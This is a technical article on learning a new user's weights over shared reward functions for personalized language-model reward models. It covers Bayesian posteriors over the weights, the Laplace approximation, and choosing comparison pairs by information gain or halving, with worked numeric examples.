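# Choosing Comparisons to Learn a New User's Reward Weights

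## Estimating one new user's weights over shared reward functions

A reward model is a function that scores a language model's response to a prompt. Developers use the scores to train the language model to give responses people like. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a single reward model on the pooled choices of many raters. Pooling serves some users poorly when people disagree. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin et al., 2025) gives the example of a subjective question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. If the system always gives the majority's answer, 49% of users get the one they like less. A separate reward model for each person would fix that, but few people would make enough comparisons to train one. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld,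 Faltings et al., 2025), such a model needed over 500 comparisons from a single user to reach full performance.

A less resource-intensive design shares a small set of reward functions across all users and gives each user a vector of weights over them. For a new user, only the weights are unknown, and the system can learn them by showing the user pairs of responses and asking which response in each pair they prefer. The number of answers it needs depends a good deal on which pairs it shows.

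Suppose there are two shared reward functions, one scoring conciseness and the other formality. Ana reads answers on her phone between meetings, and her weights are 4 on conciseness and 1 on formality. Ben pastes answers into letters to clients, and his weights are 1 and 3. Both ask how to end a lease early. Response A is short and chatty, scoring 0.8 for conciseness and 0.2 for formality. Response B is long and formal, scoring 0.3 and 0.9. Ana's reward is 4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 3.4 for A and 2.1 for B. Ben's rewards are 1.4 and 3.0. Ana therefore ranks A higher and Ben ranks B higher, even though each response's conciseness and formality scores are the same for both users.

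A user's reward for response y to prompt x is the weighted sum w·phi(x, y), where phi(x, y) is the vector of basis scores and w is the user's weight vector. Three groups proposed this form at about the same time. Shenfeld and colleagues call their version Personalization via Reward Factorization (PReF). Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, started from collaborative ranking, which predicts one person's tastes from other people's. Barreto and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, call theirs a reward-feature model.

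People do not choose with perfect consistency, so all three add the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a gap in reward into a probability. Let z be the feature difference, phi of the first response minus phi of the second. Then

P(user prefers the first response) = sigmoid(w·z), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

For the two lease answers, z = (0.5, −0.7). Ana's w·z is 1.3, so she picks A about 79% of the time, while Ben's is −1.6, so he picks A about 17% of the time. Anything the two responses share cancels out of z, so the choice carries no information about it.

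### Where the shared reward functions come from

Conciseness and formality are only example features. In these systems, a neural network learns phi from the comparisons of many raters, instead of someone writing it by hand, and each comparison is labeled with an identifier for the rater who made it.

Learning the reward features with rater identifiers improves predictions for new users. Barreto and colleagues fitted personal weights to the internal features of an ordinary reward model, trained without distinguishing raters. With ten answers from each new user, this predicted 62.9% of their choices, compared with 62.6% without personalization and 70.5% with features learned using the identifiers. The number of raters also matters. In the same group's theoretical analysis, the bound on the error does not shrink to zero with more answers per rater if the set of raters stays fixed. For a given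 number of comparisons, the bound is tightest when each one comes from a newly drawn rater.

PReF's training procedure wants something slightly different, namely several people judging the same pair. It starts from a matrix with one row per rater and one column per pair of responses, holding a 1 where the rater preferred the first response and a 0 where they preferred the second. If the model is right, the log-odds of the underlying probabilities are a product of two thin matrices, one of user weights and one of feature differences. PReF recovers them in two steps:

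1. A singular value decomposition (SVD) of the observed matrix, cut off after the chosen number of bases, gives starting values for every rater's weights and every pair's feature difference. The zeros and ones are only a noisy stand-in for the probabilities, but the decomposition still picks up the main patterns. The network then learns to reproduce the pair values from the text.
2. Gradient descent adjusts the network and the weights together to maximize the Bradley-Terry likelihood of the answers, with an L2 penalty (a charge proportional to the squared length) on each rater's weights.

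The first step uses an SVD to set the starting values because the likelihood depends on products of two unknowns and has many local optima. When Shenfeld and colleagues used random starting values instead, results varied much more between training runs, especially for new users.

Few datasets have the overlap this needs. PRISM, a collection of conversations and ratings from about 1,500 people around the world, was designed to have none, so Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants from their written profiles. PReF's results on PRISM are therefore based on GPT-4o's impressions of those people. Fifty simulated people judged each pair, on 2,262 prompts selected for controversy, which gave about 110,000 judgements, only 3% of the full matrix.

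The factorization is also not unique. For any invertible matrix R, replacing phi with R·phi and multiplying the weights by the inverse transpose of R leaves every reward unchanged. In the example, the two bases could instead be the sum and the difference of conciseness and formality. Ana's weights would then be 2.5 and 1.5, the feature difference would be (−0.2, 1.2), and w·z would still be 1.3. Because the rewards are identical, no number of comparisons could distinguish the two descriptions. The L2 penalty discourages extreme scales, but rotating the axes does not change it, so the penalty does not align the axes with human concepts.

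So a single learned basis may not mean anything, and Ana could not sensibly set her weights by hand. Meaning can sometimes be recovered afterwards. On a dataset built from seven known attributes, Shenfeld and colleagues took the principal components of the learned scores, showed GPT-4 the responses at either end of each, and got back labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) starts with named reasons instead. A language model reads human choices from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' responses, and proposes a reason for each choice, such as a liking for concise responses. Such names help anyone inspecting a profile, but estimating w does not require them.

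### Fitting the weights

Once training is over, the system freezes phi. Each answer from a new user is then a known vector z with a label a, which is +1 if the user chose the first response and −1 otherwise, and PReF picks the w that minimizes

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−a w·z)) + (β/2)‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over the answers so far and β sets the strength of the penalty. This is ordinary logistic regression. It has a single minimum, and a handful of unknowns: Shenfeld and colleagues used six bases on PRISM and eight on the dataset with seven attributes. The awkward products of unknowns have gone, because only one of the two factors is still unknown.

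LoRe minimizes the same sum without the penalty and keeps w on the simplex, so the weights are nonnegative and add up to one. The reward-feature model has neither penalty nor constraint. When there are fewer answers than bases, some w will nearly always explain every answer, and scaling up that w always improves the fit. Without a penalty or constraint, the loss therefore has no minimum and the weights grow without bound. PReF's penalty and LoRe's simplex constraint both prevent this. Barreto and colleagues run a fixed number of gradient steps, which stops this growth in practice.

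The simplex also limits which preferences LoRe can represent. A user who dislikes conciseness would need a negative weight on it, which LoRe can only approximate with a separate basis that rewards length. And when every basis scores the first response higher, LoRe predicts that every user will prefer it. Barreto and colleagues describe the loss of expressiveness as slight, which seems fair as long as there are enough bases to represent both liking and disliking each quality.

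LoRe and the reward-feature model learn from whatever examples they are given, which in the experiments were drawn at random. PReF instead chooses pairs based on how uncertain its estimate of w still is.

### How well a few answers predict the rest

The table gives the accuracy that Bose et al. and Barreto et al. report for predicting the choices of people who were not in the training data. The last column gives the accuracy of a single reward model shared by everyone.

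| Method and data | Answers per new user | Personal weights | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 9 | 93.3% | 86.4% |
| LoRe, PersonalLLM, least diverse users | 9 | 96.1% | 93.1% |
| LoRe, Reddit summaries | 50 | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| LoRe, PRISM | 3.9 on average | 71.0% | 61.0% |
| Reward-feature model, synthetic users | 5 | 58.9% | 62.6% |
| Reward-feature model, synthetic users | 10 | 70.5% | 62.6% |
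| Reward-feature model, synthetic users | 30 | 76.6% | 62.6% |

PersonalLLM is a favorable test for LoRe. The dataset holds the scores of ten existing reward models, and Bose and colleagues made each user by drawing simplex weights over the ten, which is exactly the kind of user LoRe assumes. Each comparison was also between the user's best and worst responses. With the human annotators of the Reddit summaries, LoRe gained 2.4 points over the shared reward from 50 answers. The ten-point gain on PRISM (here using the participants' own ratings) is more impressive but harder to explain, because fewer than four answers cannot determine many weights. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from the personal part of the model.

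The reward-feature results show what happens at the very start. Barreto and colleagues built each user as a set of likes and dislikes over 13 measurable properties of text, such as length and the share of adverbs, and drew the examples at random. With one answer, accuracy was 54.8%. With five it was still below the shared reward, so personalizing at that point made predictions worse. Somewhere between five and ten answers it began to pay. (The figure for 30 answers has a margin of about eight points either way.)

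Shenfeld and colleagues report that PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85% after 5, 10 and 20 answers from simulated users with two preferred traits each. They call these numbers AUC-ROC in the text (the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one) but win rates in the caption, so the numbers are best read as a trend. Variational preference learning, a rival method that encodes the user's answers with a neural network, scored 78%, 80% and 80% on the same test, so it started about level with PReF but improved less.

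This evidence is mostly about predicting choices between existing responses. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) objects that work in this area, including PReF and LoRe, assumes a better reward model yields better responses. PReF partially tests this assumption on PRISM, though with language models as both the users and the judge. The judge preferred PReF's personalized responses to unpersonalized ones 76.7% of the time after five answers and 80.2% after ten, compared with 61.9% for responses that followed instructions the PRISM participants had written for themselves.

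### How many bases

More shared reward functions can describe finer differences between people, but each one adds a weight to estimate from the new user's answers. With 40 answers per user on PRISM, Shenfeld and colleagues found diminishing returns beyond six functions. They suggest choosing the number without a search by finding where the eigenvalues of the training matrix flatten out, which also happens at about six.

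Six may not be the best number of bases for real people, because it comes from GPT-4o's role-play, which may well vary less than they do, and from one budget of answers. With ten answers, the best number could be smaller. Bose and colleagues choose the number by cross-validation, from 2 up to 50. Barreto and colleagues generated preferences from 13 properties of text, and accuracy held steady as users grew more diverse only when the model learned at least 32 features. If there are too few bases, no choice of pairs can make up for it, because z cannot represent a taste that phi does not cover.

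### The geometry of one answer

Ana's unknown weights can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the weight on conciseness on the horizontal axis and the weight on formality on the vertical. The lease pair, with z = (0.5, −0.7), defines the line w·z = 0, which passes through the origin at right angles to z. Anyone whose weights lie on that line would be indifferent between the two responses. When Ana picks A, her answer is evidence that her weights lie on the side where (for positive weights) conciseness counts more than 1.4 times as much as formality. With three bases the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane.

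The answer multiplies the plausibility of each w by sigmoid(w·z), which is one half on the boundary, rises toward one on the favoured side and falls toward zero on the other. Weights on the other side become less plausible but are not ruled out. Suppose a second pair has z = (0.1, −0.6), with its boundary where conciseness counts six times as much as formality. If Ana picks the more formal response, the two answers together favour a wedge where the ratio of conciseness to formality is between 1.4 and 6, which contains her true ratio of 4. Plausibility falls only gradually across the upper edge, though, because with her weights the second choice was nearly a coin toss (55% to 45%). Every boundary passes through the origin, so the favoured sides only locate the direction of w, and its length has to be inferred from how reliably she chooses.

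Any w well inside the wedge is consistent with both answers, and a fitted vector is just one of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes earlier factorization methods for treating each user as a point with no measure of uncertainty. This is slightly unfair to PReF, which computes a confidence region when it chooses pairs, but PReF still uses a single weight vector to generate responses.

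The geometry also explains why random pairs waste answers. A gradient step on one answer moves w along z by an amount proportional to the probability that the current weights gave to the opposite answer. If the two responses score alike on every basis, z is close to zero and the estimate barely moves. This will often happen with two samples from the same model answering a factual question, where Ana's choice is close to random. If one response is plainly worse, say garbled or off topic, every plausible w lies on the same side of the boundary. The current weights already give her choice a high probability, so the estimate again barely moves. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) extends LoRe by separating what users have in common from where they diverge. A pair that differs only in the common part is wasted in this second way.

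Such pairs are common enough that researchers remove them. Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models in place of users, and the models agreed so often that the group discarded every example on which two or fewer differed from the majority. Shenfeld and colleagues filtered their PRISM prompts for controversy and had a model rewrite one response in each pair to suit a particular user. Ordinary traffic would presumably contain more of these uninformative pairs than either test. Even on data built to bring out differences between users, PReF needed 15 answers when it selected the pairs and more than 40 to reach the same accuracy with random pairs.

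## From a few answers to a probability distribution over the weights

To predict whether a pair would be wasted, a system needs a measure of how plausible each weight vector is given the earlier answers. A posterior provides this, unlike a single fitted w.

Suppose a new user has either Ana's weights, (4, 1), or Ben's, (1, 3), and the system starts with even odds, called the prior. The user compares the two lease answers and picks A. The likelihood of this choice is 79% with Ana's weights and 17% with Ben's. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior probability and rescaling the results to add up to one gives Ana's weights a probability of 82%. On the second pair, with z = (0.1, −0.6), the user picks the more formal response. Ben would do this 85% of the time and Ana 55%, so the probability of Ana's weights falls to 75%. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), a method for matching users with language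 models, uses the same calculation over a finite list of possible objectives.

Real users can have any weights, so the prior becomes a density p(w), and the posterior is

p(w | answers) ∝ p(w) × Π sigmoid(a w·z),

where the product runs over the answers and a is +1 or −1 as before. Each new answer multiplies in one more sigmoid. The order of the answers makes no difference. Nor does it bias the result if the system chose later pairs in light of earlier answers, because those answers are already in the product.

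The rescaling takes one addition with two candidates, but with six continuous weights it requires a six-dimensional integral that has no closed form. Systems therefore either approximate the posterior with a Gaussian or draw samples from it.

### Why an L2 penalty is a Gaussian prior

Take a Gaussian prior centered on zero, with variance 1/β in every direction. The negative logarithm of the posterior is then PReF's loss L(w) plus a constant: the sigmoids supply the sum over answers, and the prior supplies the penalty (β/2)‖w‖². PReF's fitted w is therefore the peak of a posterior, and β is the precision of the prior, meaning one over its variance. (In their paper, Shenfeld and colleagues print the penalty with a plus sign in a quantity they maximize, where it should have a minus.)

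Without the prior, there may be no peak, because if some w gets every answer right, scaling it up keeps raising the likelihood. Statisticians call such answers separable, and a list is often separable even when it has more answers than there are bases. Cover's theorem counts the labelings that a plane through the origin can separate. With six bases, it implies that a user who flipped a coin for each of ten answers would produce a separable list about 75% of the time, and a user with real tastes would do so more often.

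Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, measured how unstable the fits become. They used language models to simulate people with different tastes and estimated each one's weights over 16 to 29 rewards, with and without a prior. On a story-writing task, they fitted weights to separate samples of 25 answers from the same simulated person. Without a prior, the fitted vectors differed by 1.40 on average, on a scale where 2 means two vectors put no weight on the same reward. With the prior, the posterior means differed by 0.09.

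However, the prior can also make personalization worse. Shen and colleagues used the estimated weights to merge specialized models into a personal one, and the simulated people often preferred the models built without a prior. After 100 answers, the models without a prior won 72% of the decided comparisons on radiology summaries and 55% to 57% on the other two tasks. The prior in that experiment pulls everyone's estimated weights toward equal values, which may hide what is distinctive about a person.

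A weak penalty also implies a strong assumption about how consistent people are. Shenfeld and colleagues list a regularization weight β of 0.02. If that value also applies when fitting a new user, the prior standard deviation on each weight is about 7. For a pair whose z has length 1, this prior gives a two-in-three chance that the user would make the same choice more than 95% of the time. It is easy to make this assumption by accident when treating β as just a tuning parameter.

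### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. First, the system finds the peak ŵ by minimizing the loss. It then computes the Hessian,

H = prior precision + Σ sigmoid′(ŵ·z) z zᵀ,

and takes the inverse of H as the covariance Sigma. Here sigmoid′ is the slope of the sigmoid, equal to p(1 − p) when the predicted probability is p. The matrix z zᵀ adds curvature along z and none at right angles to it. The user's choice does not appear in H directly, and affects it only by moving the peak.

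Consider two bases, the prior N(0, I), and a pair with z = (2, 0), so that the responses differ only on the first basis. The user prefers the first response. The loss is

log(1 + exp(−2w₁)) + (w₁² + w₂²)/2.

Setting its slope in w₁ to zero gives w₁ = 2 sigmoid(−2w₁), which has the solution w₁ ≈ 0.52, since sigmoid(−1.04) ≈ 0.26. The slope of the sigmoid there is 0.26 × 0.74 ≈ 0.193, and the only nonzero entry of z zᵀ is a 4 in the top left corner. The top left entry of H is therefore 1 + 4 × 0.193 ≈ 1.77, and the variance of w₁ falls from 1 to 1/1.77 ≈ 0.56. The second weight still has its peak at 0 and a variance of 1.

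The estimate of the second weight does not change because the answer carries no information about it and the prior treats the two weights as independent. Shen and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons give no direct information about directions in which none of the pairs differed, though they can still give indirect information through the prior. If the prior had a correlation of 0.5 between the two weights, the same answer would also move the estimate of w₂ to 0.26 and reduce its variance to 0.89. With independent weights, five answers always leave at least one direction of a six-basis model unchanged from the prior, however well the system chose the pairs.

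Sigma also corrects predictions for what the system does not know. The uncertainty about the reward gap on a new pair is the variance zᵀ Sigma z. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* uses a probit model, which replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative normal curve Φ. In this section's notation, its predicted probability is

Φ(ŵ·z / √(2ω² + zᵀ Sigma z)),

where ω is the size of the answer noise. A larger variance pulls the prediction toward one half. In the worked example, plugging the peak into the sigmoid predicts that the user would repeat the same choice 74% of the time, while averaging over the exact posterior gives 70%.

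### Sampling the posterior

Sampling represents the posterior as a set of weight vectors, with more of them where w is more plausible. Metropolis-Hastings, the classic method, generates them by a random walk. From the current w, it proposes a small random move and computes prior times likelihood at both points. If the new point scores higher, the walk moves there. If it scores lower, the walk moves there with probability equal to the new score divided by the old one, and otherwise counts the old point again. In the worked example, a proposal to move from (0.5, 0) to (−0.5, 0) has a ratio of 0.27/0.73, so the walk accepts it 37% of the time. The unknown scaling constant cancels out of the ratio, so the method never has to compute the integral.

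Practitioners discard the early samples, which reflect the arbitrary starting point, and often thin the rest because neighboring samples are nearly identical. They can then answer most questions by counting the remaining samples. For example, the share with w·z > 0 estimates the probability that the user's reward is higher for the first response.

*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Lee and Ok, 2024) uses Metropolis-Hastings with a uniform prior over the simplex. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) uses an adaptive version because the shape of the posterior is unknown, and notes that rerunning the sampler for every question is slow. Shen and colleagues use the No-U-Turn Sampler, which follows the slope of the posterior to take longer steps. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic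 Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* trains an encoder to output the distribution, which avoids a separate calculation for each user.

### Which computation suits five to twenty answers

With a Gaussian prior, the posterior has only one peak, so the Laplace approximation cannot be centered on the wrong one. Its errors come from skew. An answer makes weights on one side of its boundary implausible but leaves a long tail on the other, which a symmetric Gaussian cannot represent. The table compares the approximation with numerical integration for a user who always prefers the first response when z = (2, 0).

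| Prior variance | Answers | Mean of w₁: Laplace / exact | Variance of w₁: Laplace / exact | Chance that w₁ < 0: Laplace / exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.52 / 0.61 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 24% / 22% |
| 1 | 10 | 1.32 / 1.49 | 0.29 / 0.33 | 0.7% / under 0.1% |
| 50 | 1 | 1.96 / 5.60 | 10.3 / 18.7 | 27% / 4% |

When the prior variance is 1, the approximation's errors are small enough that they would rarely change which pair to ask about next. When it is 50, which corresponds to β = 0.02, the approximation is poor. It gives a 27% chance that the user's preference is the opposite of what the answers suggest, when the true chance is 4%. More answers improve the approximation if they disagree with one another or cover different directions, but a run of consistent answers in a new direction makes it poor again.

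With five to twenty answers, the Laplace approximation is adequate if the prior is Gaussian and its spread is realistic. Sampling is safer when the penalty is weak or the weights have hard limits. On the simplex, for instance, a Gaussian assigns probability to weights that aren't allowed. The prior that Shen and colleagues use there has a density that rises without bound toward the edges, so the highest point of the posterior can be a misleading summary. With six or eight weights, drawing a few thousand samples takes little computation, and the main drawback is that the sampling must be redone while the user waits.

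Neither computation can make up for missing answers. In simulations where the prior was correct, the 90% intervals that Shen and colleagues computed contained the true weights 89% of the time after ten answers. Intervals from the prior alone contained them just as often and were slightly narrower on average. When the fitted prior was twice as concentrated as the true one, coverage fell to between 71% and 84%. With 16 or more weights and so few answers, the intervals depend mostly on the prior. PReF uses six to eight bases, so it has fewer weights to estimate from the same number of answers.

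### What the length of w means

The direction of w describes a user's tastes, and its length describes how reliably their choices follow those tastes. A user with weights (2, 0.5) ranks every pair of responses as Ana does, but picks A in the lease example 66% of the time, while Ana picks it 79% of the time. A user with weights (40, 10) picks A practically every time.

Reliability depends on more than how much someone cares, since people also hurry, misread, or tap the wrong button. In a common model of this, the choice probability is sigmoid(w·z/τ), where the temperature τ is larger for a noisier user. Doubling both w and τ leaves every probability unchanged, so we can't distinguish a person who cares a lot but answers carelessly from one who cares half as much and answers carefully, from any set of pairs. PReF implicitly sets τ to 1, so the length of w reflects both how much the user cares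 and how carefully they answer.

Fixing the length of w removes the ambiguity by convention. Shen and colleagues keep w on the simplex and estimate τ alongside it. Ana's (4, 1) becomes (0.8, 0.2) with τ = 0.2, and Ben's (1, 3) becomes (0.25, 0.75) with τ = 0.25. Putting w on the unit sphere instead allows negative weights. Ana's vector is then (0.97, 0.24), and the choice probability needs a multiplier of 4.1. Both conventions give everyone's weights the same size, and the temperature still combines how strongly people feel with how carelessly they answer.

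The temperature τ should stay free. Shen and colleagues rescale each z so that its largest entry is 1 in absolute value, which on the simplex keeps w·z between −1 and 1. If τ were fixed at 1, every predicted probability would fall between 27% and 73%, even for someone who always chooses the shorter response. LoRe has no personal temperature. Its learned bases can be large enough to allow decisive choices, but two users with the same tastes who answer with different levels of care will get different weights. Oh and colleagues prove that with a finite assumed reliability and random pairs, the estimate may fail to converge on the true weights however many answers the user gives, and they change the update rule to fix this.

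A free temperature seems to compensate for some kinds of error that the model does not include. When Shen and colleagues flipped 15% of the simulated answers at random, their 90% intervals for the simplex weights still contained the true values 87% to 91% of the time. This is reassuring about occasional slips, but the intervals depended heavily on the prior.

Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, take a middle course in their work on robot signals. Their prior is uniform over the unit ball, so w can have any length up to one. This prior favors long w, and so reliable users, because in eight dimensions, the fewest they tested, 57% of the ball's volume lies within 0.1 of the surface. They score their estimates by cosine similarity, which ignores length. That is reasonable when the only goal is to rank responses, since changing the length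 of w never changes a ranking. But length matters for predicting how often a user will choose each response, and so for how much we can learn from the next answer.

### Why a predictable answer teaches little

If every plausible w gives an answer a probability of about 98%, that answer barely changes the posterior, because the likelihood scales it almost evenly and normalizing undoes the scaling. Each answer adds p(1 − p) z zᵀ to the Hessian, and p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. For the same z, an answer that the model predicts with 99% confidence adds about a twenty-fifth as much precision as one it gives a 50% chance.

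Suppose the system has settled on Ana's weights and shows her a good response next to a garbled one, with z = (0.8, 0.8). The features differ more than in the lease pair, but she picks the good response 98% of the time. Her choice adds a precision of 0.023 along this z, compared with 0.125 for the lease pair along its own z. If she picked the garbled response, the estimate would move a long way, but that happens about once in fifty tries and is as likely to be a slip as a sign of her tastes.

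Consistent answers can leave more uncertainty than inconsistent ones. After ten identical choices with z = (2, 0), the Laplace variance of w₁ is 0.29. It would be 0.09 if the user had chosen each response five times, because an even split is strong evidence that w₁ is close to zero. Ten identical choices show that w₁ is large but not how large, since a user with a weight of 2 would make the same choice 98% of the time and a user with a weight of 3 would make it 99.8% of the time.

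## Choosing pairs by information gain or by halving the possibilities

The system learns little from an answer it can predict, or from one that is unpredictable because the user is choosing almost at random. A good selection criterion therefore has to separate uncertainty about w from inconsistency in the user's choices, as information gain does. Halving is a simpler criterion that picks the pair whose two answers are equally likely, but it works well only if the user is about equally consistent on every pair.

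### What information gain measures

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a choice between two responses, where the user picks the first with probability p, it is

h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This is zero when the choice is certain and reaches its maximum, ln 2 ≈ 0.69, when p is 50%. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

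Information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior over w from hearing one answer. The idea of scoring an experiment this way goes back to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. Computing it directly is slow, because the system has to update the posterior for both possible answers to every candidate pair and measure the entropy each time. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided this by rearranging the formula. The expected fall in entropy is the average, over w and the answer a, of

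ln [ p(w | a) / p(w) ],

where p(w) is the posterior before the new answer. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals P(a | w) / P(a), which contains only probabilities of answers. Taking the average gives

information gain = h(p̄) − E[h(sigmoid(w·z))], with p̄ = E[sigmoid(w·z)],

where both expectations run over the current posterior. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) sets out the same derivation line by line.

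The first term is the system's uncertainty about which response the user will pick. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the system knew w, because the user does not always choose the response with the higher reward. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the part of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing w, which is the only part an answer can reduce.

Suppose again that a new user is equally likely to have Ana's weights or Ben's. The table gives scores for three pairs from the earlier examples: the two lease answers, the pair where Ana was almost equally likely to choose either response, and the good response next to a garbled one.

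| z | Ana / Ben picks the first | Entropy of the predicted answer | Expected entropy once w is known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.7) | 79% / 17% | 0.692 | 0.486 | 0.206 |
| (0.1, −0.6) | 45% / 15% | 0.613 | 0.559 | 0.054 |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 98% / 96% | 0.130 | 0.128 | 0.002 |

The direct calculation gives the same result for the lease pair. Before the user answers, the entropy over the two candidates is 0.693. It falls to 0.465 if the user picks A and to 0.507 if they pick B, so the expected fall is 0.206.

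The second pair scores lower than the first, even though its answer is nearly as uncertain, because Ana would be close to guessing. Most of that uncertainty would remain even if the system knew her weights w. Houlsby and colleagues call the criterion Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) because it is high when the plausible values of w each predict an answer confidently but predict different answers.

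### Scoring every pair in a pool

With samples from the posterior, the calculation takes a few lines of code:

1. Draw M weight vectors from the posterior.
2. For each pair in the pool, compute sigmoid(w·z) for every sampled w.
3. Average these probabilities to get p̄, and separately average their entropies.
4. Subtract the average entropy from h(p̄), and show the user the pair with the highest result.

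A pool of N pairs needs N × M probabilities and one set of M samples, while the direct method would need 2N posterior updates. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), a study of robots that learn what people want, used 100 samples and a pool of 500,000 pairs. That requires 50 million probabilities per question, which an ordinary processor can compute in roughly a second. The direct method would require a million posterior updates. For a language model, generating the responses and computing phi takes more computation than calculating these probabilities. But a thousand responses to one prompt make 499,500 pairs, so the reward network has to run only a thousand times.

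A hundred samples give a rough score. For z = (0, 2) under the prior N(0, I), the true information gain is 0.23 nats, and the estimate is typically off by about 0.02. The choice among the top pairs is therefore partly luck, but this does little harm because those pairs are about equally good.

The Laplace approximation makes sampling unnecessary. The score then depends only on ŵ·z and the variance zᵀ Sigma z. *Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-sample* (2024) approximates the first term with

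p̄ ≈ sigmoid(ŵ·z / √(1 + π zᵀ Sigma z / 8)),

and handles the second as Houlsby and colleagues did, by replacing the entropy curve with a bell curve that has an exact average. For z = (0, 2), this shortcut gives 0.25 instead of 0.23.

Approximating the posterior as a Gaussian can cause larger errors than the bell-curve formula. On a medical dataset, Houlsby and colleagues measured how much information a system loses by choosing its question with an approximate score. The loss was 0.16% with the bell-curve formula, about 42% with a Laplace posterior, and 7.5% with expectation propagation. Expectation propagation also uses a Gaussian, but it matches means and variances instead of the curvature at the peak. The classifier they tested had far more freedom than a handful of weights, so the loss with six bases is probably smaller. It should be largest with a very wide prior and a run of consistent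 answers, the conditions under which the Laplace approximation was worst earlier.

If the user's temperature τ is also unknown, the system can sample w and τ together and use sigmoid(w·z/τ) in step 2. The score then includes information about how carefully the user answers as well as about their tastes. To measure only the information about tastes, Houlsby and colleagues average the probability over τ for each w before taking the entropy in the second term. Bıyık and colleagues found a related correction much slower because it needs a new set of w samples for each τ, so they chose to learn w and τ together instead.

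*Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) uses the same score outside language models and robots, to learn how a decision maker weighs several objectives. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) offers a method for when the pool is too large to score every pair. It samples weight vectors from the posterior, keeps a varied subset, produces one candidate that suits each vector, and computes information gain only for pairs of those candidates.

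### Halving the possibilities

Suppose the system has a list of candidate weight vectors and, as an idealization, the user never makes a mistake. The halving method, generalized binary search, picks the pair that divides the remaining candidates most evenly between the two answers, then deletes the candidates inconsistent with the user's answer. If every question halved the list, ten questions would be enough to narrow 1,000 candidates to one, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and no method can guarantee doing it in fewer.

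The pool may contain no pair that divides the candidates evenly. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, gives conditions under which a nearly even split is always available until few candidates remain. Linear rewards meet these conditions if the system can show pairs with any feature difference, and his bound is then 18 questions for 1,000 candidates. With an unfavorable pool, each answer might remove only one candidate.

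When answers are noisy, the system keeps a posterior instead of a list, and halving means choosing the pair with p̄ closest to 50%. Robotics researchers call this volume removal, after a 2017 paper by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues. Multiplying the posterior by an answer's likelihood, without rescaling, removes some of the posterior's volume, and the system picks the pair that removes the most on average. The first answer has probability p̄ and removes 1 − p̄ of the volume, while the second has probability 1 − p̄ and removes p̄. The expected amount removed is 2p̄(1 − p̄), which is largest when p̄ is 50%.

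So halving keeps the first term of information gain and drops the second. Under the prior N(0, I), every pair has p̄ = 50% by symmetry, even two copies of the same response, so halving cannot guide the choice of the first question. For example, it gives z = (0, 2) and z = (0, 0.1) the same score, although their information gains are 0.23 and 0.001 nats. A user whose second weight is 1 would pick the first response 88% of the time in the first pair and 52% in the second.

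On later questions, halving can favor uninformative pairs. Shrinking z pulls every predicted probability toward 50%, so a near-duplicate pair often ranks above a pair with a clear difference. For the user who has either Ana's weights or Ben's, the lease pair has p̄ = 47.7%. Two drafts that differ in the same way but only a tenth as much, with z = (0.05, −0.07), have p̄ = 49.6%, so halving would choose them. Their information gain is 0.003, about an eightieth of the lease pair's. Sampling error also favors near-duplicates. With 100 samples from N(0, I), the estimate of p̄ is typically off by three percentage points for z = (0, 2) and by a quarter of a point for z = (0, 0.1), so the near-duplicate will almost always seem closer to an even split.

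Halving is the right criterion if the user makes mistakes at the same rate on every pair. The second term of information gain is then the same for every pair, so dropping it does not change the ranking. Houlsby and colleagues make this point about regression, and *Near-Optimal Target Learning With Stochastic Binary Signals* cites a 2011 proof that, for searches along a line with a constant error rate, asking at the median of the posterior reduces entropy the most. The Bradley-Terry model instead assumes that people make more mistakes on pairs whose rewards are closer.

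Houlsby and colleagues ran experiments comparing information gain with choosing the question whose answer is most uncertain, which is equivalent to halving. On a dataset with a block of noisy points along the decision boundary, the uncertainty criterion did poorly because it kept selecting those points. On data with little noise, the two performed about equally well. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) proves that halving is near-optimal without noise but can perform very poorly with it.

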